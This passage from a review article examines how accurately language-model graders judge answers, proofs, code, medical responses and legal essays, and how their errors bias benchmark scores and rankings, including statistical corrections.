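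GPT-4o was not used to select the responses, but many of the same ones are probably hard for it too. If nine in ten responses were easy, and GPT-4o judged 99% of those and 76% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be 96.7%, close to its score on the xVerify data. The smallest xVerify model also scores lower on VerifierBench (79.8%) than on its developers' test set (96.9%).

GPT-4o's part in labelling the xVerify data may also have raised its score there.

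VerifierBench scores also depend heavily on whether the grader may reason. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that let general models reason before their verdicts:

| Checker | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6%, no reasoning | 82.6%, with reasoning |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.1%, no reasoning | 85.6%, with reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.0%, no reasoning | 88.4%, with reasoning |
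| xVerify-8B | 80.8%, no reasoning | 78.0%, no reasoning |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8%, no reasoning | 89.9%, no reasoning |

The general models gained between 16 and 26 points. The two papers' different averaging methods cannot explain the gain, because each general model's new score is higher than its best score on any single subject in the original test. The trained checkers, which gave immediate verdicts both times, scored slightly lower in the second test. Zheng and colleagues also changed the prompt, which may account for some of the general models' improvement.

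With reasoning, GPT-5 scored 91.8%, two percentage points above CompassVerifier-32B. Most of CompassVerifier's lead in the original test therefore came from testing the general models without reasoning. Reasoning had made almost no difference to GPT-4o on the easier xVerify data.

### Which sciences are hardest

For each of its five subjects, SCI-VerifyBench has 350 real responses and 150 answers that a language model rewrote into a different but equivalent form. The team favoured items on which five language models disagreed, so error rates on this benchmark are also higher than usual.

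GPT-5 scored 90.4% on general questions, 89.0% on biology, 88.0% on chemistry, 82.6% on mathematics and 74.6% on physics. Most other models also scored lowest on physics. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics and physics to the algebra needed to match two answers, such as factoring an expression or expanding it as a series.

GPT-5 made many of its errors on the rewritten answers, where its accuracy was below 50% in both mathematics and physics. If that figure refers to the 150 rewritten items in each subject, GPT-5 must have correctly judged more than 96% of the real mathematics responses and more than 85% of the real physics responses.

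Some of the apparent errors may come from graders applying a stricter standard than the annotators did. The annotators counted two answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other, so a grader that also required the form the question asked for would be marked wrong for rejecting an equivalent answer in another form.

### How much training helps

Trained checkers look best on their own developers' benchmarks. CompassVerifier-32B beat GPT-4o by 14 points on VerifierBench. Feng and colleagues compared the two on three benchmarks that neither team had made, and let GPT-4o reason. CompassVerifier beat GPT-4o by 0.3 points on the ordinary part of VerifyBench and by 4.3 on the hard part, but trailed it by 0.7 on SCI-VerifyBench. OpenAI's o3 was within about 2 points of CompassVerifier on all three.

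To see what training itself adds, one can compare a checker with the model it was built from. Feng and colleagues' paper allows this for two of their checkers:

| Model | VerifyBench, ordinary | VerifyBench, hard | SCI-VerifyBench | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 870 |
| The same model after training, with Python | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |
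| Qwen3-32B | 94.7% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 799 |
| The same model after training, no Python | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 1 |

Training reduced the smaller model's errors on the hard part of VerifyBench by about half, although some of that gain must come from access to Python. The larger model made about a third fewer errors after training, without Python and while writing a single token instead of about 800. Accuracy on ordinary responses had less room to improve, because both models were already right nearly 95% of the time.

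Training therefore helps most when a developer needs millions of verdicts at low cost from a small model, and less when they can afford to run a strong general model on a few thousand answers. Trained checkers can also fail when the prompt is unlike those in their training data, as some did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, concludes that trained checkers are more accurate than general models but still miss valid variants of an answer. It also reports that general models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. The 20-point figure no longer holds for newer models. GPT-5.4-Mini's score fell by only 6 points between the ordinary and hard parts of VerifyBench.

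### Rules first, then a language model

Some evaluations, such as the physics benchmark StudyBench, use a grader only for answers that the rules reject. The grader can still account for most of the final score. In one StudyBench run, the rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then accepted 1,753 of the others, raising the model's score from 11% to 37%. Chen and colleagues calculate that the rules found only 30% of the correct answers, but this calculation treats the grader's verdicts as correct.

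Compared with using the grader alone, this design can prevent some false rejects, because the rules may accept a correct answer that the grader would have rejected. It cannot prevent false accepts, because every answer the rules reject still goes to the grader.

An audit of *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search, compared its grading pipeline with human markers on 1,800 responses. The pipeline checks for an exact match and then uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. It agreed closely with the human markers (kappa of 0.93) but accepted 851 answers, while they accepted 793, which raised the average score by 3.2 points. These figures imply about 61 false accepts and 3 false rejects. The proportions could differ in mathematics, where an answer can be written in more ways.

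If false accepts are the greater concern, an evaluator can use strict rules alone, although they will miss some correct answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared strict symbolic rules with an 8-billion-parameter grader on 400 mathematics responses. The researchers found no false accepts by the rules. In every disagreement, the grader had accepted an answer that the rules had not.

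Rules can also reject answers, which saves more calls to the grader, but then they have to be more accurate than the grader on the answers they decide. Zhao and colleagues tested this with simple rules that compared exact text, numbers, option letters and fixed labels such as "yes" and "no". The rules decided 502 of the 8,295 responses and were right on 96.4% of them. The grader, GPT-5.4-Mini, would have been right on 98.6% of the same responses, so adding the rules slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 91.15% to 91.02%. Simple rules mostly decide easy cases, which a good grader usually gets right anyway.

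AutoVerifier, the team's own system, uses much narrower rules. The team collected 5,000 labelled examples and had GPT-5.5 look for recurring errors and write short programs to correct them. A program could return "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict, and the team kept it only if it introduced no errors when rerun on the examples. One program accepts "6.79" for a torque of 6.79 N·m, but only if the question specifies the unit. Another distinguishes capital from small letters in genotypes, because AaCCRr and AaCCrr are different.

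On the benchmarks, these programs decided 2,665 responses, leaving the grader 32% fewer to judge. The programs made no errors on those responses, where GPT-5.4-Mini alone would have made 149. Average accuracy over the four sets rose from 91.3% to 93.1%. The same programs raised Qwen3-4B's average from 89.3% to 91.6%.

A perfect record on 2,665 responses is surprising because the team itself doubts some of the benchmarks' labels. The team found no test question copied into its 5,000 examples, but a trial on newly written questions would be more convincing. Building the programs took about 7 billion tokens, which the team prices at roughly $770 to $5,100, depending on the model. That expense makes sense for a checker that will run many times, but probably not for a single benchmark.

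## Accuracy on proofs, code, medicine and law

A grader can check a short answer with one comparison to a reference, but a proof, program or legal essay has no single line to compare. Even when it ends in a definite answer, that answer alone doesn't determine the grade. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check the reasoning behind models' correct final answers to competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when its proofs also had to be correct, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

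One bad step can invalidate a long proof, so the grader has to judge every step. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, it will object somewhere in 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% of sound 30-step proofs. A more tolerant grader would raise fewer false objections but miss more real gaps.

A sound proof may also use a different approach from the reference solution. Many exams award points for partial progress, so the grader must decide how many points to deduct for each flaw. A marking scheme, which is a rubric for one problem, gives some guidance. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem. It divides 7 points among four steps, but limits the score to 5 if the final lemma is flawed and to 3 if the argument stops after the second step.

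Experts disagree about such marks too. The fair question is therefore whether a grader differs from an expert more than a second expert would.

### Whether a proof is correct

Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

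If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the judges on 90.8% of proofs. By the same reasoning, its error rate q satisfies 0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.908, so q is also about 5%.

On this evidence, GPT-5 was about as reliable as one expert. But the calculation assumes that the judges and GPT-5 all make errors independently. If they tend to miss the same subtle gaps, they are all wrong more than 5% of the time. For most of the project, the judges also saw a list of possible problems that a language model, o4-mini, had found in each proof. These lists could have made the judges more likely to agree with a model, although the team found no significant change in the judges' agreement with o4-mini after the lists were introduced.

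Graders did worse on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts scored more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. Two experts scored each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven general-purpose models then scored the same proofs with a rubric. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

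| Grader | Proofs it passed | False accepts, share of bad proofs | False rejects, share of good proofs | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 82% | about 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 79% | about 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 74% | about 0.28 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published rates. A grader that passed every proof would agree with the experts 67.7% of the time, so Llama 4 Maverick's 74% is a poor result. Even GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the proofs the experts failed.

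Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as closest to the experts because its pass rate is nearest to theirs. The match is partly luck, since its false accepts and false rejects largely cancel out. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate is slightly further from the experts', but more of its individual verdicts are right.

The direction of error varied with the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 points too high on average, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 points too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 points too low. Experts in complex analysis tend to accept a standard step without a written justification, while the models penalized proofs that left it out.

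It is not clear why GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with experts less often than the older GPT-5 did on competition proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro graded more advanced mathematics, the cut-off at 0.9 can turn a small difference in score into opposite verdicts, and the two teams used different prompts.

Gonzalez and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalizes proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The team concludes that more detailed instructions do little to improve grading. But the experts had used the more permissive rubric throughout, so following the stricter one should have lowered the correlation. The result suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly didn't apply the stricter rule, or that few proofs relied on such theorems, and it doesn't rule out that a better rubric could help.

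### How many points a proof deserves

A marking scheme made a large difference in the study by Ma and colleagues. Their test set has 435 proofs that three reasoning models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7, using marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted. When more than one expert scored a proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

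The table shows how often each grader came within one point of the experts' score. The figure in brackets is the grader's average error in points, with a plus sign where it scored too high.

| Grader | Solution and scheme | Scheme only | Solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.5% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.4) | 65.3% (+0.5) | 49.5% (+0.9) |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% (+0.3) | 74.9% (−0.2) | 57.0% (+0.8) | 46.5% (+1.0) |
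| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% (+0.6) | 70.0% (+0.2) | 39.9% (+1.3) | 36.6% (+1.5) |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% (+1.8) | 50.4% (+1.0) | 36.0% (+1.9) | 31.9% (+2.6) |

No grader matched the experts, and taking the median of five o3 runs raised o3's figure only to 77.7%. Without a solution or a marking scheme, all four graders were too generous, especially with bad proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average.

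The scheme helped much more than the solution. For three of the four graders, adding the solution to the scheme even made the scores slightly less accurate. In Lin's test on Taiwanese exam questions, by contrast, removing the criteria made no difference as long as the judges kept the official answer. The scheme probably mattered more for the proofs because most of them were incomplete, and a model solution shows what a full proof looks like but not how many points to give a partial one.

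The graders were accurate partly because they used the same marking scheme as the experts. When o3 used a new scheme, generated by the same model and prompt as the original, its scores moved away from the experts'. A team that writes its own scheme can therefore expect its grader to agree less with outside markers than the table shows.

The best instruction depended on the grader. o3 was most accurate when the prompt allowed it to credit other valid routes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when told to follow the scheme strictly, which cut its average over-scoring from 0.6 to 0.3 points. When given the solution and the scheme, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many on average but scored o3's proofs almost correctly. o3 did not favour its own proofs.

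Ma and colleagues also read a sample of o3's worst errors. The model gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the grading scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. Other proofs got too little credit because o3 penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or demanded a justification for every small step.

Newer models still have trouble with subtle errors. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and inserted errors that should cost a chosen number of points. This produced 48 flawed solutions, which two experts scored. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

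κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one marker gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The weights are the squares of the point differences, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

The experts' weighted kappa was 0.76. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. None of the 14 models tested reached 0.70, even with the solution and the marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53. Most of the errors were again on the generous side. In the four models that the team examined most closely, a majority vote over 16 runs gave these results:

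| Grader, with solution and scheme | Weighted kappa | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.2 |

This test is unusually hard because nearly every line of a flawed solution matches the reference, so a grader that looks for similarity will give it high marks. Errors that models make on their own may be easier to spot. With only six problems, one awkward marking scheme could also shift the results noticeably.

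Ospanov and colleagues improved a model's grading by having it argue for every possible grade. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the grades are, one at a time. The software returns most often to grades that have been rated highly or that it has rarely tried. After 16 rounds, this raised the weighted kappa to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with new mathematics that has neither.

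Teams that run mathematics benchmarks still rely on people to grade proofs. Luong and colleagues trusted their automatic grader on short answers, but used expert marks for all their main results on proofs. Their automatic proof scores correlated closely with the experts' scores across public models, but a grader can achieve this while marking many individual proofs wrongly, because errors partly average out over a benchmark. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, had two human judges mark every proof because its developers considered automatic grading insufficient. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) described a partly automatic process for the same platform, with a panel of models and manual review. For two university competitions, the organizers' official juries marked the models' proofs.

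### Code

Because programs can be run, automatic tests often replace a grader. But tests give little credit for an unfinished program, and exams usually give some. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied two university coding exams, one in computer vision with 570 students and 35 points, and one in machine learning with 1,038 students and about 65 points. Two people marked every submission independently. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points on the vision exam and 5.13 on the machine-learning exam.

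The graders received the question, a rubric, a reference solution and the student's code, but did not run the code or see its output. The table shows how far their marks on the vision exam were, on average, from the mean of the two human marks, with a neutral prompt and with one that told the grader to be harsh.

| Grader | Neutral prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
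| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 9.66 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 26.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 26.04 |

The best result with the neutral prompt was 1.64 points, from Gemini 3 Flash. Comparing this with the 2.61-point difference between the humans makes the model look better than it is, because the model is compared with the mean of two human marks, which contains less random error than either mark alone. If every marker's errors are independent with variance σ², the difference between two humans' marks has variance 2σ², but the difference between a third marker's mark and their mean has variance 1.5σ². A model as reliable as one human would therefore differ from that mean by about √(1.5/2) × 2.61 = 2.26 points.

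By that standard, both Gemini models were better than a human marker, GPT-5.5 was about as good, and Claude Opus 5 was worse. Habibullah and colleagues reached the same conclusions by comparing each model with the two humans separately. Gemini 3 Flash differed from a single human by 2.07 points on average. On the machine-learning exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.40) and GPT-5.5 (3.54) were clearly below the corresponding threshold of about 4.4 points, and Claude Opus 5 (4.37) was level with it.

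"Better" here means closer to the human markers than they were to each other. If both humans made the same mistake, a model that also made it would score well.

The harsh prompt differed from the neutral one only in a short preamble, which told the grader to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models were off by more than 8 points on the vision exam, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Replacing the harsh adjective with "fair" while keeping the two rules made little difference. The rule against partial credit alone made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small give everyone zero. Larger models were generally not much more resistant, though the largest in the table was only slightly affected.

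On the machine-learning exam, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had graded too generously with the neutral prompt, so grading more harshly offset some of their error. An instruction that improves a grader on one exam can therefore make it much less accurate on another.

The harsh prompt also led some graders to give scores that contradicted their own comments. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 of the 570 students zero on the first question, but in 86 of those cases its comments listed points for correct work. The same happened in 152 of the 357 zeros from Qwen3-Coder-30B. Both human graders gave one student full marks, 12 out of 12. The model's comments awarded that student 10 points, but its score field contained 0.

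The score may have followed the rule against partial credit while the comments followed the rubric, which awards points item by item. The team tested this by removing the itemized breakdown from the prompt. This should have helped if the two instructions conflicted, but all five models tested became less accurate. A table of points remained elsewhere in the prompt, so the test did not remove the conflict completely, and the cause is still uncertain. Software that reads only the score would have missed the contradiction, but comparing the score with the sum of the itemized points would have caught it.

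Other prompting methods did not fully undo the effect of the harsh prompts. Marking each rubric item in a separate call brought only one of four models back to a usable level. Having the model reconcile a harsh mark with a neutral one worked better, but was little or no better than using the neutral prompt alone. Fine-tuning five small models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams was much more effective. When tested on other students, their average error on the vision exam fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points, and none of the three harsh prompts raised it by more than 0.1. All five models agreed with the human markers at least as closely as the markers agreed with each other. However, these models were trained specifically for marking and tested on the same two exams they were trained on, so the result may not carry over to new exams.

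### Medicine

Medical benchmarks such as HealthBench divide the mark among criteria written by doctors, so the grader decides one narrow point at a time. This simplifies partial credit, but the grader must still interpret each criterion correctly. In a test by Bagaria and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B often failed to do this and kept answering "violated" after they reversed the criterion. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on medical answers as agreement with three larger models.

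Neither result measures agreement with physicians, so neither can show whether a grader is as reliable as a physician. Testing that would require at least two physicians to judge the same criteria independently.

### Law

Legal essays have a correct conclusion, but much of the mark depends on the quality of the argument. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam, in which five candidates each answered three questions on partnership and company law. Every marker scored each answer from 0 to 10, given the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation.

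The team studied Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro in detail. The table shows agreement within each group of three markers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is negative when markers agree less than they would by chance.

| Answers | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |

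The examiners and the models were equally consistent on two of the questions. The whole difference in consistency comes from question 2, and mostly from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation allows 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but has no rule for a missing citation.

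The three models identified the omission every time and gave between 5.5 and 7 points. Of all 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 points on the three answers, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner's scores. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the majority view among experts and miss a legitimate minority view. The pattern is clear in these data, but the minority view comes from one examiner's scores on three answers. Several models also gave scores between those of the majority and the strict examiner.

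Models can share errors, so their agreement with the examiners is more informative than their agreement with each other. On average, the three main models agreed with an examiner about as well as another examiner did. The mean correlation was 0.63 between a model's scores and an examiner's, and 0.60 between two examiners' scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only fifteen answers, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

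The three models also marked every answer three more times at temperature zero, with a different random seed each time. Alpha across the runs was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Since a seed should have no effect at temperature zero, the variation must have another source, such as rounding. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for the same answer averaged 0.39 points and reached 1.16 at most. This variation is small compared with the gap of four points or more between the strict examiner and the others on the disputed answers.

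Smaller models had faults that an average score would not show. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, using only two values on a scale that allowed half points. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks to answers with the right conclusion even when it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments.

### How the fields compare

The table compares each grader with experts who marked the same kind of work. Lower numbers are better only in the vision exam row.

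| Task | Measure | Between experts | Between grader and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs, correct or incorrect | Agreement | 90.4% | 90.8% (GPT-5) |
| Competition proofs, 0 to 7 points | Within one point | 87.5% | 76.5% (o3) |
| Proofs with inserted errors | Weighted kappa | 0.76 | Below 0.70 (best of 14) |
| Computer-vision exam, 35 points | Average difference | 2.61 | 2.07 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
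| Thai bar essays | Average correlation | 0.60 | 0.63 (three models) |

Model graders fall short of experts mainly when they have to find one flaw in a proof and decide how many marks to deduct for it. Grading errors matter less in an exam total, which adds up many small decisions, because errors in opposite directions cancel. On the vision exam, for example, the rank correlation between human marks and those from Google's small Flash-Lite model was 0.84 for the whole exam but only 0.65 for one of its questions.

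Models that grade proofs are usually too lenient, especially without a marking scheme. On code, whether they are too lenient or too harsh depends on the model and the exam. With the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 5 marked both exams too low, while 15 of the 17 open-weight models marked the machine-learning exam too high.

The code results also depend most on the prompt. One added rule made several open-weight graders useless but changed the leading commercial models' scores by about two points or less. For proofs, what the prompt included mattered more than the style of its instructions. The bar-exam study used the same instructions for all its models, so it can't show how much different wording would change the marks.

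Models can also match experts more easily when the experts disagree more with each other. The proof markers practised together and discussed their disagreements, while the bar examiners deliberately had no joint preparation. If the examiners had first agreed on how to treat a missing citation, their scores would probably have been closer together, and the models would have had to follow the same rule to match them as well.

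## How grading errors change scores, rankings and training

A benchmark score is the share of answers that the grader accepts, so it includes some wrong answers and misses some correct ones. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, a the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The expected score is

s = θa + (1 − θ)f

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%. With a strict prompt, the grader accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so the measured score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. With a lenient prompt, it accepts 99% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so the score is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 67.4%. The strict prompt's score is within one percentage point of the true accuracy because its three false rejects and two false accepts per 100 answers nearly cancel.

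The size of the bias also depends on how good the model is:

| True accuracy | Score, strict prompt | Score, lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.0% | 43.7% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 67.4% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 91.1% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the score is too high when θ is below f / (f + 1 − a) and too low when θ is above it. This threshold is 50% for the strict prompt and about 95% for the lenient one, so the lenient prompt inflates the scores of almost all models, especially weak ones.

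Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If the grader has the same a and f for two models, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by a − f. The 60-point gap between the best and worst models in the table becomes 54 points with the strict prompt and 47.4 with the lenient one, but the order stays the same.

### Recovering the true accuracy

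Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (s − f) / (a − f)

The corrected scores for the two prompts are (0.59 − 0.05) / 0.90 and (0.674 − 0.20) / 0.79, both 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

To use the correction, evaluators need to know a and f, so they need people to mark a sample of the answers. The sample should resemble the answers in the benchmark. Error rates from VerifierBench would make the correction far too large because its responses are deliberately hard.

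The measured rates are uncertain. If they are estimated from 100 answers that people marked correct and 100 they marked wrong, the 95% interval for the corrected score is about ±3.4 points with the strict prompt and ±4.2 with the lenient one, even on a benchmark so large that the choice of questions adds no error. The correction is still useful for the lenient prompt, which has a bias of 7.4 points, but it would probably add more error than it removes for the strict prompt, which has a bias of only 1 point.

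If people are marking 200 answers anyway, one could ignore the grader and report the share they mark correct. With a true accuracy of 60%, that estimate has an interval of about ±6.8 points, so the grader still helps here. But Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. By their formula, a grader equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on those labels. One that is right 95% of the time does so for any true accuracy between about 6% and 94%, so good graders with reference answers should usually help.

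### When the grader treats models differently

The correction can mislead if the error rates differ between models and the evaluator measures them on only one. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 60%. The grader accepts 98% of the first model's correct answers but only 90% of the second's, which use unusual notation. If it also accepts 3% of wrong answers from both, the models score 60.0% and 55.2%. Applying the first model's error rates to both widens this false gap from 4.8 points to just over 5.

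The distortion is much larger with a poor grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on 717 multiple-choice biology questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and had to decide without a reference whether it led to the correct option. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. But one of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct responses and 99% of Qwen's, and it accepted more than 60% of the wrong responses from both. These are its estimates of Gemma's lead:

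| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human-marked sample of each model, adjusted | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The second row is worse than the first because the correction divides the raw gap by a − f, which was only 0.38 for Qwen. For Gemma it was 0.09, so the third row's interval is too wide to be useful. The last method starts from the human marks on a sample of each model's responses, then adjusts them by the difference between the judge's score on the remaining responses and its score on the sample. It gives a poor judge less weight. It identified the right winner, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

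Biology was the worst of Fiedler's four subjects, and a grader with a reference answer would rarely be this inaccurate. But the raw scores also put Gemma about 4 points behind in mathematics, where the two models were practically level. A small lead therefore means little until someone has checked the grader's error rates on both models' answers. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found correction methods like the one in the last row more precise than the 1978 formula.

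### Random errors and shifts in strictness

Verdicts that change between runs affect a score much less. If 25 of 500 verdicts are coin flips, the score has a standard deviation between runs of √(25 × 0.25) / 500, or 0.5 points. The choice of questions matters more, with a standard deviation between different sets of 500 of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. The table extends this to other sizes, with 5% of the verdicts as coin flips.

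| Questions | Run-to-run noise | Choice of questions | Strict to lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 500 | 0.5 points | 2.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 8.4 points |

More questions reduce the first two sources of error and repeated runs reduce the first, but neither reduces the third. This fits the earlier experiments, where ten reruns left Gemini's top models unchanged but a new prompt made Qwen2.5-72B far more lenient. A shift in strictness mostly cancels when one grader with one prompt marks every model, but not when a company compares its new model's score with one another team published using a different grader.

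Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grader's scores vary between runs in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector. GPT-4o Mini judged 200 items per task ten times at temperature zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single item's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. Averaging over 200 items removed most of this variation, leaving 95% intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

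Even judge noise this small could swap many of the 39 models in the ranking, because the average gap between neighbours is only 0.006 to 0.009 on the benchmark's three tasks. The limited number of questions also makes the ranking less certain. On question answering, the intervals overlapped for 36 of the 38 neighbouring pairs.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. When Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 judged the same items, scores for one item varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. GPT-4o Mini gave an average score of 0.823 for faithfulness (whether an answer keeps to its source), while Mistral gave 0.898. GPT-4o Mini tended to reject an answer unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. The judges also ranked the items differently, so subtracting a constant from one judge's scores would not make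 them agree. They agreed most on the factual correctness of short answers, the task closest to answer checking.

### Replacing or updating the grader

Evaluators often have to change graders, because companies retire old models and release better ones. Scores from the new grader may not be comparable with earlier ones, even if it is as accurate as the old grader or more accurate overall. For example, the strict prompt above gives the right verdict on 95% of answers and produces a score of 59%. A grader that accepts 98% of correct answers and 9.5% of wrong ones is also right 95% of the time, but it gives the same model a score of 62.6%.

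Evaluators also can't assume that a newer or larger grader is better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. The judges mostly had to choose the better of two responses. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a reliable gain, both from Qwen3's smallest model to the next size up. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and on one dataset Qwen3's largest model scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest model's 77.9%. The tests could have missed small gains, since they used between 419 and 1,997 examples.

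The essay audit *LLM Judges as Raters* measured changes in strictness directly. The study fixed its hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. It included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
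| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
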